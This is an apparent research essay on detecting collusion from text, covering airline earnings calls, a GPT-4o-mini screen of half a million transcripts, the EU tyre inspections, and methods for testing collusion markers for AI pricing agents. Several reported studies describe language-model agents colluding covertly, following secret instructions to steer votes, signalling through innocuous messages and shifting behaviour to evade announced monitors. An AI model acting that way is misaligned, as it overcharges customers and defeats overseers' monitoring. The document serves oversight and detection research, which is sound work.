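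One innocent explanation is that each airline told its investors about its own plan to cut seats and then carried it out. If so, an airline should offer fewer seats after its own announcement, whatever its rivals said. Aryal and colleagues found a reduction only when the legacy airlines on the route discussed capacity discipline at the same time.

When airlines all talk about cutting capacity and then all cut it, the cuts are hard to explain as separate reactions to what each airline heard. In the laboratory market, if two of the three sellers cut their supply from 18 to 15 each, the third earns most by raising its own from 18 to 21, because the cuts leave it more customers. By the same logic, a competing airline that hears its rivals plan to shrink should see a chance to grow, although real airlines face constraints that the laboratory sellers did not.

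Shared shocks are the harder objection. When fuel prices jump or passengers stay at home, every airline has reason to cut seats and to assure investors that it is disciplined. Comparing two routes of the same airline in the same quarter removes shocks that hit the whole airline, but a slump in one city can still affect every airline that flies there. The evidence comes from real markets, where nobody assigned the announcements at random, so it can't quite establish that the announcements caused the cuts, although Azevedo and colleagues say the study showed this.

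The finding also gives little support for searching for the phrase alone. A phrase that comes up in 54% of an industry's calls can't identify which calls are collusive. The estimated effect depends on all the rivals on a route using the phrase in the same period, so a detector would have to analyze the companies' calls together and include data on which routes they share.

### Screening half a million transcripts

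Azevedo and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Duso, Harrington, Kreuzberg and Sapi as the first to use a computer to search a large collection of company statements for collusion. The study used a dictionary of word pairs, such as "raise price" and "competitor should", and scored each company by how many times those pairs appeared in its statements in a quarter.

Azevedo and colleagues replaced the dictionary with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it to score each transcript from 0 to 100 for signs that the company was trying to coordinate with competitors, and to list the excerpts that supported its score.

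| Step | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| All transcripts, 2002 to April 2025 | 498,602 |
| Score of at least 75 on the first reading | 4,360 |
| Average of at least 75 over 11 readings | 600 |
| Highest averages, checked by Harrington | 301 |
| Collusive content, in his judgment | 109 |

About 86% of the transcripts that a model judge first scored 75 or more had a lower average score after ten more readings, so most of the first alarms were due to chance. An overseer who uses a model judge should run it several times before acting on a high score.

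Harrington rejected 192 of the 301 transcripts, or 64%. Collusive transcripts are rare, so even a screen with a low error rate will produce many false alarms. Harrington accepted a transcript if the company connected its own restraint, such as higher prices or lower output, to what its rivals or the industry were doing or should do. In 163 of the rejected transcripts, the company discussed its own conduct or the state of the market without making that connection. These included 67 in which it described limiting its own supply, 48 in which it discussed higher prices or its power to charge them, and 14 in which it discussed mergers and closures in the industry. The other 29 rejected transcripts had no relevant content.

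The transcript with the highest score, 86.25, was a call by the Canadian grocer Loblaw. The researchers removed it from the audit because it described Loblaw's past participation in a bread cartel, which the model had apparently scored as an attempt to form one.

Harrington's rule is easy to apply to Kirby, which runs tank barges. Its chief executive said in 2018 that Kirby had retired vessels and that "we need the industry to mirror our actions". If he had mentioned only Kirby's own vessels, the statement would have been ordinary news for investors.

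Other cases that he accepted are harder to judge. In May 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for oil, the producer Continental Resources said that everyone needed to keep cutting back while the slump lasted. In 2018, the tissue maker Essity said that its competitors needed higher prices as much as it did. Both companies could have been describing a shock that hit the whole industry. Mentioning rivals is more suspicious than mentioning only one's own costs, but it doesn't show that anyone cut output or raised prices more than they would have under competition.

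The audit also has limits. Harrington is one of the researchers, he knew that the model had given every transcript a high score, and he read only the excerpts it had chosen. Nobody coded the transcripts a second time, so agreement can't be measured. Harrington judged whether the words could help companies coordinate but didn't check what the companies did afterwards.

The screen also missed most of the transcripts that people had already rated as collusive. Of 135 such transcripts, the model flagged 42 on the first reading and only 17 after the repeated readings. It made far fewer mistakes on the 254 others, flagging 8 at first and 1 after repetition. The rated transcripts came mostly from the airline study and from the parent company of the truck rental firm U-Haul. The researchers had used the same set to choose their prompt, so the model might do worse on new transcripts.

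Subject matter may have affected the scores as well. The model flagged pulp mills, paper mills and flat glass at 11 to 14 times the average rate. Azevedo and colleagues find these high rates reassuring because the industries are prone to cartels. But the prompt asked about capacity and prices, which executives in these industries have to discuss with investors whether or not they collude. Testing the model on companies in the same industries that were known to be competing would help separate the two explanations.

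Azevedo and colleagues propose using the model as a first filter and having people investigate further. They tried this on GOL, a Brazilian airline that had seven of the 109 transcripts, more than any other company. When they looked more closely at the market, they found what they consider convincing evidence that two airlines had used public statements to coordinate capacity cuts.

### The tyre inspections

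The European Commission has acted on a screen of this kind. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*, officials searched several hundred thousand earnings calls for nearly 100 two-word terms about a company's strategy, such as "price discipline", and more than 400 about its competitors, such as "industry following". Alston & Bird (2025) reports that the search covered more than 350,000 transcripts from almost 15,000 companies, dating from 2004 to 2022, and that the Commission found no systemic problem.

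About half of the calls contained at least one of the terms, so a single match meant very little. The main tyre manufacturers had a significant number of matches, and officials then read their calls to see how the executives had used the words. The Commission based its case for inspections on that reading.

The Commission suspected that tyre makers had used public statements to tell one another how they intended to price replacement tyres. Mondaq reports that inspectors arrived unannounced on 30 January 2024. The investigation covers Michelin and five other companies.

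A statement can inform investors and invite rivals to follow at the same time. Michelin asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision, arguing that all the suspicious remarks came from the question-and-answer part of its calls, where it had to reply to analysts. On 9 July 2025, the court rejected that argument and accepted the Commission's view that neither analysts' questions nor disclosure rules protect a company from suspicion of signalling its prices to rivals.

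The court did annul part of the decision. It found too little evidence to justify an inspection covering the period before 16 January 2019, and the Commission can't use anything it seized that relates to that period (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case*, 2025). Squire Patton Boggs explains that the Commission had no evidence from that period and had relied on later statements about it. The timing of a message therefore matters in court as well as in the laboratory. Michelin said in September 2025 that it would not appeal (Crofts, *Michelin declines further EU court fight over tire-cartel raids*, 2025).

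Ashurst explains that, under the ruling, an inspection is lawful if the evidence makes collusion plausible, even when an innocent explanation is plausible too. Such explanations matter only if the Commission decides to punish the companies. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether, say, higher rubber prices could explain what the executives said, and they did not rule on whether the tyre makers had broken the law. Azevedo and colleagues still described the investigation as a current case in March 2026.

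To prove an agreement, an authority would have to address those explanations by comparing the companies' prices with their costs and looking for signs that rivals had accepted an invitation to collude, rather than responded to the same market conditions. Public statements can be part of that evidence. In a case about baggage fees at Delta and AirTran, a US court wrote that collusive communications can occur in "statements on earnings calls".

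Text comes closer to being sufficient evidence when the statement itself is the offence. An invitation to collude can be unlawful even if nobody accepts it. The US Federal Trade Commission charged U-Haul with an "invitation to collude", citing its parent company's public statements, and the case ended in a settlement in 2010. The owner of a pricing agent could adopt a similar rule and forbid the agent from asking rivals to raise prices. An overseer could enforce that rule using the messages and a list of the agent's competitors, without showing that any price had changed.

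## Testing a marker against outcomes

An overseer has to compare agents' messages with their actions to learn whether the agents will overcharge customers, and not just whether they broke a rule about what they may write. A careless comparison can make almost any marker look reliable.

### Setting up the test

An overseer of petrol stations who wants to test the marker that did best among human sellers, an accepted price proposal, should write down the exact rule for spotting it, and any score threshold, before seeing any outcomes. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the rule until it fits the data they happen to have.

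*Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of language models submit verdicts on each other's work. It uses a model judge whose instructions are unchanged from earlier research. The judge finds an agreement only if one agent commits to accepting the other's work and the other responds with the same commitment, or if one proposes a rule for both and the other explicitly agrees. An unanswered proposal doesn't count, and neither do two unrelated statements.

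The outcome should come from records that can be interpreted without reading the chat. *Sticky Collusion* calculates its other rates directly from the verdicts the agents submitted. For the petrol stations, the overseer would use prices and costs.

Promises can be checked in the same way. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between language models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. A model judge and a fact-checking program flagged emails that contained false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion. The researchers then checked 525 promises to send money or goods against the simulator's records. Agents kept 56.9% of the 58 promises in flagged emails and 31.5% of the 467 in neutral ones. The outcome measure is sound, but the result is only a correlation. Agents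 may be more likely both to write manipulative emails and to keep their promises when a deal matters more to their business.

The text also has to come before the outcome, because otherwise a marker could be detecting a report of what has already happened. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that this timing makes a large difference. In their experiment, committees of three to eight language-model agents discussed a decision in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other option.

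Two model judges read the discussions and estimated whether each agent was secretly coordinating. Mohsin and Rahman measured the judges' performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both judges scored 0.97 when the transcript included the vote and 0.67 when it stopped before the vote. Timing may not explain the whole drop, because the lower figure includes failed attempts and the higher one seems to cover only successful ones. But a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option, without using the discussion, scored 0.990 after the vote and could detect nothing before it.

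The next step is to test the marker on models and markets that played no part in choosing it. Mohsin and Rahman wrote each secret instruction in five ways and scored every run with a detector trained on other scenarios and wordings. When they moved one detector from the committees to a code-review task, it still ranked the runs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994). But the threshold that had produced 1% false alarms on the committees produced 2.5% on code review, and a threshold moved from code review to the committees produced 4.0%. That detector uses the models' internal activity instead of their messages, but false alarm rates for text scores could easily change in the same way.

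Messages from the same market also resemble each other, so 1,000 messages from ten markets are much weaker evidence than 1,000 from separate markets. Li and colleagues flagged 12.6% of emails. They resampled whole simulations from their set of 20 and got a 95% interval of 8.9% to 16.6%. Treating every email as independent would have given about 11.3% to 13.9%, an interval a third as wide.

### What the text adds to the prices

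Even a marker that passes these tests may be useless to an overseer who already has the price data. In a hypothetical set of 100 markets, 50 have high prices this week. Sellers write "stay at 1.80" in 40 of the high-price markets and 10 of the low-price ones. Prices are sticky, so 90% of this week's high-price markets and 10% of its low-price markets have high prices next week, whether or not sellers write the phrase.

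| | High price this week | Low price this week | High price next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sellers write the phrase** | 40 | 10 | 37 of 50 |
| **Sellers don't write it** | 10 | 40 | 13 of 50 |

The phrase doesn't help predict next week's price if this week's price is already known. On its own, it is a strong predictor, since 74% of the markets that contain it have high prices next week, compared with 26% of the others.

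To measure what the text adds, the overseer can make two forecasts for unseen markets, one from past prices and costs and one that also uses the marker. The marker's contribution is the gain in accuracy from the first forecast to the second. This comparison measures only predictive value, so it can miss a causal effect. If the chat had raised this week's price, adding the marker would barely improve a forecast that already uses that price.

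### Confounders in prompts and writing style

The two prompts in Fish and colleagues' market changed both what agents wrote and the prices they charged, so a marker may only be detecting which prompt an agent received.

To test whether a detector responds to collusion or just to instructions to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents the colluders' secret instructions plus a note saying that the agents had decided not to follow them. All the agents with this note voted for the colluders' option in only 4% of runs, compared with 41% for the colluders. Yet a detector rebuilt from a published design flagged 85% of these refusers and 88% of the colluders. That detector reads internal activity, but a text marker could fail in the same way if researchers had tested it only on agents with instructions to collude and agents without them.

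The note is a difference between the two groups, so Mohsin and Rahman also ran a version in which they told every agent with the secret instructions that going along was its own decision. In that version, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. These agents all had the same prompt, so a marker that separates those that joined from those that refused can't be picking up a difference in prompts. In a pricing market, the overseer could give all sellers identical prompts and let only some of them exchange messages.

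Length is another problem, because a longer chat gives a marker more chances to appear. If each sentence has a 1% chance of matching a word list by chance, a chat of 10 sentences has about a 10% chance of a match and a chat of 50 sentences about 40%. Mohsin and Rahman built a baseline that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size. It separated colluders from agents without secret instructions with an AUROC of 0.883, but from the refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542. A text marker that scores 0.88 against ordinary agents may therefore reflect little more than how much colluders write.

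Models also differ in style. In the vending-machine simulations, the share of flagged emails ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also served as the judge. Li and colleagues hid the models' names from the judge, which prevents bias from the names but not from a recognisable style. A fair test would compare collusive and innocent chats written by the same model, and report how well length alone distinguishes them.

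### How the market shapes the conversation

People also talk differently in different markets, even when they cooperate equally well. In *Strategic Environment Effect and Communication*, Hanaki and Ozkes (2022) gave 418 students the same instructions in two games. Pairs chose numbers between 0 and 28 for 30 rounds. The competitive choice was 14 and the choice that maximised joint profit was 25.5 in both games, and each of these choices earned the same profit in one game as in the other.

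The games differed in how a player should respond to the other. If one player raised its number by 1, the other's most profitable reply rose by 0.3 in the first game and fell by 0.3 in the second. Economists usually model competition over prices like the first game and competition over quantities like the second. Some pairs could chat for a minute before each choice. The average choices, worked out from the reported levels of cooperation, were:

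| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Best reply rises** | 16.0 | 22.5 |
| **Best reply falls** | 13.0 | 21.8 |

Chat raised cooperation in both games and removed most of the difference between them (p = 0.40 for the remaining difference). But in a topic model analysis, the content of the chats still depended on the game. In the first game, pairs that didn't cooperate from the start tended to reach cooperation by agreeing on gradual increases. In the second, pairs without early cooperation either jumped to full cooperation later or never reached it.

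A marker based on phrases like "two more each round" could therefore work well for sellers that set prices and badly for sellers that decide how much to produce. If an overseer pooled chats from both kinds of market, the phrase would also partly indicate which kind a chat came from. It is safer to test the marker within each kind of market first and then check whether it works in the other.

### Agents that know someone is watching

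Human sellers wrote less openly about prices when they faced fines, and software agents may also change their wording if they know about a monitor. Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity. With the threshold unchanged, their detector of internal activity caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%. It caught 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade the monitor. False alarms also dropped almost to zero because all the scores had shifted down, and a new threshold recovered many of the lost detections.

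An overseer who plans to announce the monitoring should therefore set the threshold using agents that have heard the announcement. They could measure the announcement's effect by making it in a random half of the test markets. Agents that work out for themselves that they are in a test are harder to control for. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether agents in their cooperative teams had worked this out, but they used realistic, interactive tasks, which earlier research associates with less awareness of being tested.

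### Cartels that nobody caught

Real cases are also a biased sample. Andres and colleagues point out that the available records cover cartels that were legal at the time and illegal ones that the authorities detected, but contain very little on illegal cartels that escaped detection. If careless wording helps investigators catch a cartel, it will be more common among caught cartels than among cartels in general.

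Suppose 40 cartels out of 100 name prices in writing and 60 avoid doing so. Investigators catch half of the first group (20) and 5% of the second (3). Because 20 of the 23 cartels in the case files named a price, the marker appears to detect 87% of cartels, although it detects only 40% of the full 100.

Registers of legal cartels, which economists have studied in Finland and Austria, avoid this bias because nobody had to catch the members. But firms in a legal cartel had no reason to be careful about what they wrote. A laboratory market gives a complete record of cartels, caught and uncaught. The operator of a platform for software agents could get a nearly complete record by logging every market and auditing a random sample, including markets that nobody suspects.

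### Which controls show that messages matter

Some controls can show that messages change prices. Others only measure how often a marker would appear anyway.

| Control | What it removes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers with identical prompts but no contact | Differences in instructions | The causal effect of contact if chance decides who has it, and otherwise a correlation |
| Channels opened at random | The tendency of keen colluders to seek out a chat | The causal effect of having a channel, but not of particular words |
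| Shuffled pairs that never met | Similar wording from a shared model or shared news | How much similarity to expect without contact, which is only a correlation |
| Cost shocks with no scope for agreement | Price talk with an innocent cause | The effect of costs on wording and prices, and the false-positive rate |
| Same-model comparison with a length baseline | Style and length | A correlation |
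| Random warnings about monitoring | Differences in awareness | The causal effect of the warning on wording and error rates |
| Random audits | The bias towards cartels that investigators caught | Representative error rates, which are still correlations |

In a hypothetical experiment with 200 pairs of petrol stations, a program opens a chat channel for 100 pairs chosen at random. The average price is 1.78 with a channel and 1.74 without one. Because the channels were assigned at random, the difference of 0.04 is an estimate of the causal effect of having a channel on price.

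This doesn't yet tell us what a deal is worth, since not every pair with a channel makes one. Suppose 40 of the 100 do. If the channel affects prices only through deals, the average effect of a deal is

$$\frac{\bar p_{\text{open}} - \bar p_{\text{closed}}}{\text{share of open pairs that make a deal}} = \frac{1.78-1.74}{0.40} = 0.10$$

The assumption may well be false, because sellers might also learn about each other's costs in the chat, or come to trust each other, and charge more without making a deal. The formula would then count the chat's whole effect on prices as an effect of the deals. Comparing the 40 pairs directly with the other 60 would be even worse, because sellers who make deals may have charged more anyway.

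An experimenter can isolate the effect of particular words by randomizing which message the recipient gets. Whenever a seller proposes a price, the program delivers either the proposal or a neutral message, with equal probability. The senders in both groups wanted a deal, so a difference in the recipients' next prices must come from the message. Fish and colleagues did something similar within a single agent by implanting sentences in its notes.

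Shuffled pairs serve a different purpose. Suppose the overseer suspects two sellers because their messages are unusually similar. They can pair each seller's messages with those of sellers it never met, from other markets that used the same model and had similar costs at the time. Repeating this many times shows how similar the wording of unconnected sellers tends to be. If *k* of *m* shuffled pairs are at least as similar as the real one, the p-value is

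$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If 19 of 999 shuffled pairs are at least as similar as the real pair, p is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. The similarity in the sellers' wording is then unlikely to be a coincidence, but a shared event could still explain it, as with isolated copies of a model.

For the cost-shock control, the experimenter could put each station in a separate town, where it is the only one customers can reach. The stations can message each other, but they gain nothing by agreeing on a price because they don't compete. The program then raises wholesale costs for a random half of the stations. Their agents will probably discuss and charge higher prices, and any flag for collusion is a false positive. This control doesn't test whether messages raise prices, but it does measure the false-positive rate in the situation where innocent agents are most likely to sound like a cartel.

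### Error rates on innocent transcripts

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often a text marker for collusion flags innocent chats between agents that set prices. Azevedo and colleagues' screen had 1 false flag in 254, but that figure comes from transcripts of human executives speaking in public, which were also used in choosing the prompt.

The best figures for language-model agents come from Mohsin and Rahman's committees, although those agents were voting rather than setting prices. Many of the 1,900 innocent runs could be mistaken for collusion. In 600, agents coordinated honestly over a private channel, and in 300, they refused the secret instructions. In 150, agents had an openly stated preference for the colluders' option, and in another 150, a public notice about costs favoured it. The other 700 were ordinary discussions.

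The researchers set each method's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the innocent runs, and then counted how many of the 1,000 attempts at collusion it caught before the vote:

| Method | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Classifier using tf-idf word weights | 20% |
| Small language model trained as a classifier | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 25% |

All four methods in the table missed at least three-quarters of the attempts, partly because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also built a detector that was given the option each agent had argued for in every round, and it caught only 5%. They treat this as an upper bound on what can be detected from the public record, but all four methods did better, so the wording must contain clues beyond the agents' positions. Larger commercial models, which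 they didn't test as judges, might find more of these clues.

Text-based detection works much better when agents collude openly. On transcripts from another experiment, in which agents colluded without being instructed to and said so in their channel, a simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89. By contrast, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used an environment in which agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive runs. In a blackjack game where colluders passed signals through ordinary-looking public messages, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive runs even when given examples. An error rate for collusion detection is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the agents colluded.

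Li and colleagues' vending-machine agents set prices, but the test of the judge covered every kind of misaligned email, not just collusion. Of 50 emails that one researcher labelled by hand, the judge caught 57.1% of the misaligned ones and correctly passed 97.7% of the others. With the reported 92% agreement, these percentages imply that it caught 4 of 7 misaligned emails and wrongly flagged 1 of the other 43.

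With so few emails, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 12%. The researchers repeated the work with judges from two other companies. All three judges gave the same verdicts on the 50 emails at this level, including the same four mistakes, so a majority vote would have corrected none of them.

A useful test needs far more innocent cases. A marker with a true false-positive rate of 1% has a 0.99ⁿ probability of flagging nobody in *n* innocent markets. This probability falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 300. To show that the rate is below 1%, an overseer therefore needs about 300 innocent markets with no flags, or more if the marker flags any of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

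### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an overseer monitors 10,000 pairs of sellers and 1% of them collude, so 100 pairs are colluding and 9,900 are innocent. If a text marker catches 80% of the colluding pairs and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent pairs, it flags 80 colluding pairs and 198 innocent ones. Only 80 of the 278 flagged pairs, or about 29%, collude.

It doesn't take many sellers to reach this number of pairs. An overseer who doesn't know who might be colluding has to check every pair, and 142 sellers form 142 × 141 / 2 = 10,011 pairs. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem because their audits assume the overseer already knows which agents belong to the coalition.

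The overseer might also have a price screen that catches 70% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. Alone, the screen does worse than the marker, with 70 correct flags and 495 false ones. But the overseer could choose to investigate only the pairs that both methods flag. If the two methods make their errors independently, this keeps 70% of the marker's 80 correct flags, or 56, and 5% of its 198 false flags, or about 10. The share of flags that are correct rises to 85%.

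The marker's errors may not be independent of the price screen's, however. Suppose half of the marker's false flags, 99 pairs, come from a jump in costs that made honest sellers write about higher prices and then charge them. The price screen flags all 99, plus about 5 (5%) of the other 99. The overseer is left with 56 correct flags and 104 false ones, so about 35% are correct.

| | Colluding pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
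|---|---|---|---|
| **Text marker** | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| **Price screen** | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| **Both, with independent errors** | 56 | 10 | 85% |
| **Both, with shared cost shocks** | 56 | 104 | 35% |

We can measure how much evidence the price screen adds by dividing the chance that it flags a colluding pair by the chance that it flags an innocent one. If the screen's errors are independent of the text marker's, the ratio is 0.70/0.05, or 14. But among innocent pairs that the marker has already flagged, cost shocks raise the chance of a price flag to about 0.53, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. The screen then adds almost no new information, because the same cost shocks trigger both it and the marker.

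The overseer can fix much of this by comparing each price with the competitive price at current costs. If the adjusted screen flagged only 5% of the pairs with cost shocks, the share of correct flags would return to 85%. The adjustment requires good cost data, and any remaining error in the cost estimates would probably affect many sellers in the same market at once.

An average error rate can hide this problem. If 297 of the innocent pairs had a cost shock and produced 99 of the false flags, the marker would flag a third of those pairs, even though its overall false-positive rate is 2%. Rose and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a test has a 1% false-positive level only if its false-positive rate is at most 1% for every innocent explanation considered. An overseer should at least report the rate separately for cost shocks, joint tasks and other common innocent cases.

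The combined method also catches fewer colluders, 56 instead of 80. I assumed that the two methods miss pairs independently. If the pairs that write most openly also raise prices most, the methods will tend to catch the same pairs, and the combined method could catch up to 70. In either case, it cannot catch pairs that collude without revealing it in their messages, because it requires a text flag.

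The measured error rates give less encouraging results than the invented ones. If a marker caught 25% of colluding pairs and flagged 1% of innocent ones, like the best text method in Mohsin and Rahman's test, it would make 25 correct flags and 99 false ones among the 10,000 pairs, so about 20% of its flags would be correct. The rates from Li and colleagues' 50 emails also give a share of about 20%, but with the uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone, it could be anywhere from under 5% to about 90%.

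### Collusion that a price screen can't see

Adding price data doesn't help if the screen measures the wrong feature of the prices. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidders whose bids look perfectly competitive individually but move together, which costs the seller money.

Suppose two bidders each bid 100 half the time and 80 the other half, and the seller receives the higher bid. If they bid independently, at least one bids 100 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 95 on average. If they always make the same bid, the seller receives 100 half the time and 80 the other half, for an average of 90. Each bidder's own record is the same in both cases, so a screen that checks bidders one at a time can't detect the difference however many auctions it covers.

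A screen could instead measure how often the two bids match, but honest bidders that run on the same model will also match at times, some pairs more often than others. If honest pairs match in anywhere from 50% to 70% of auctions, a pair that has arranged to match in 65% will look normal. Observing more auctions would give a more precise estimate of that pair's rate, but the rate would still be within the honest range.
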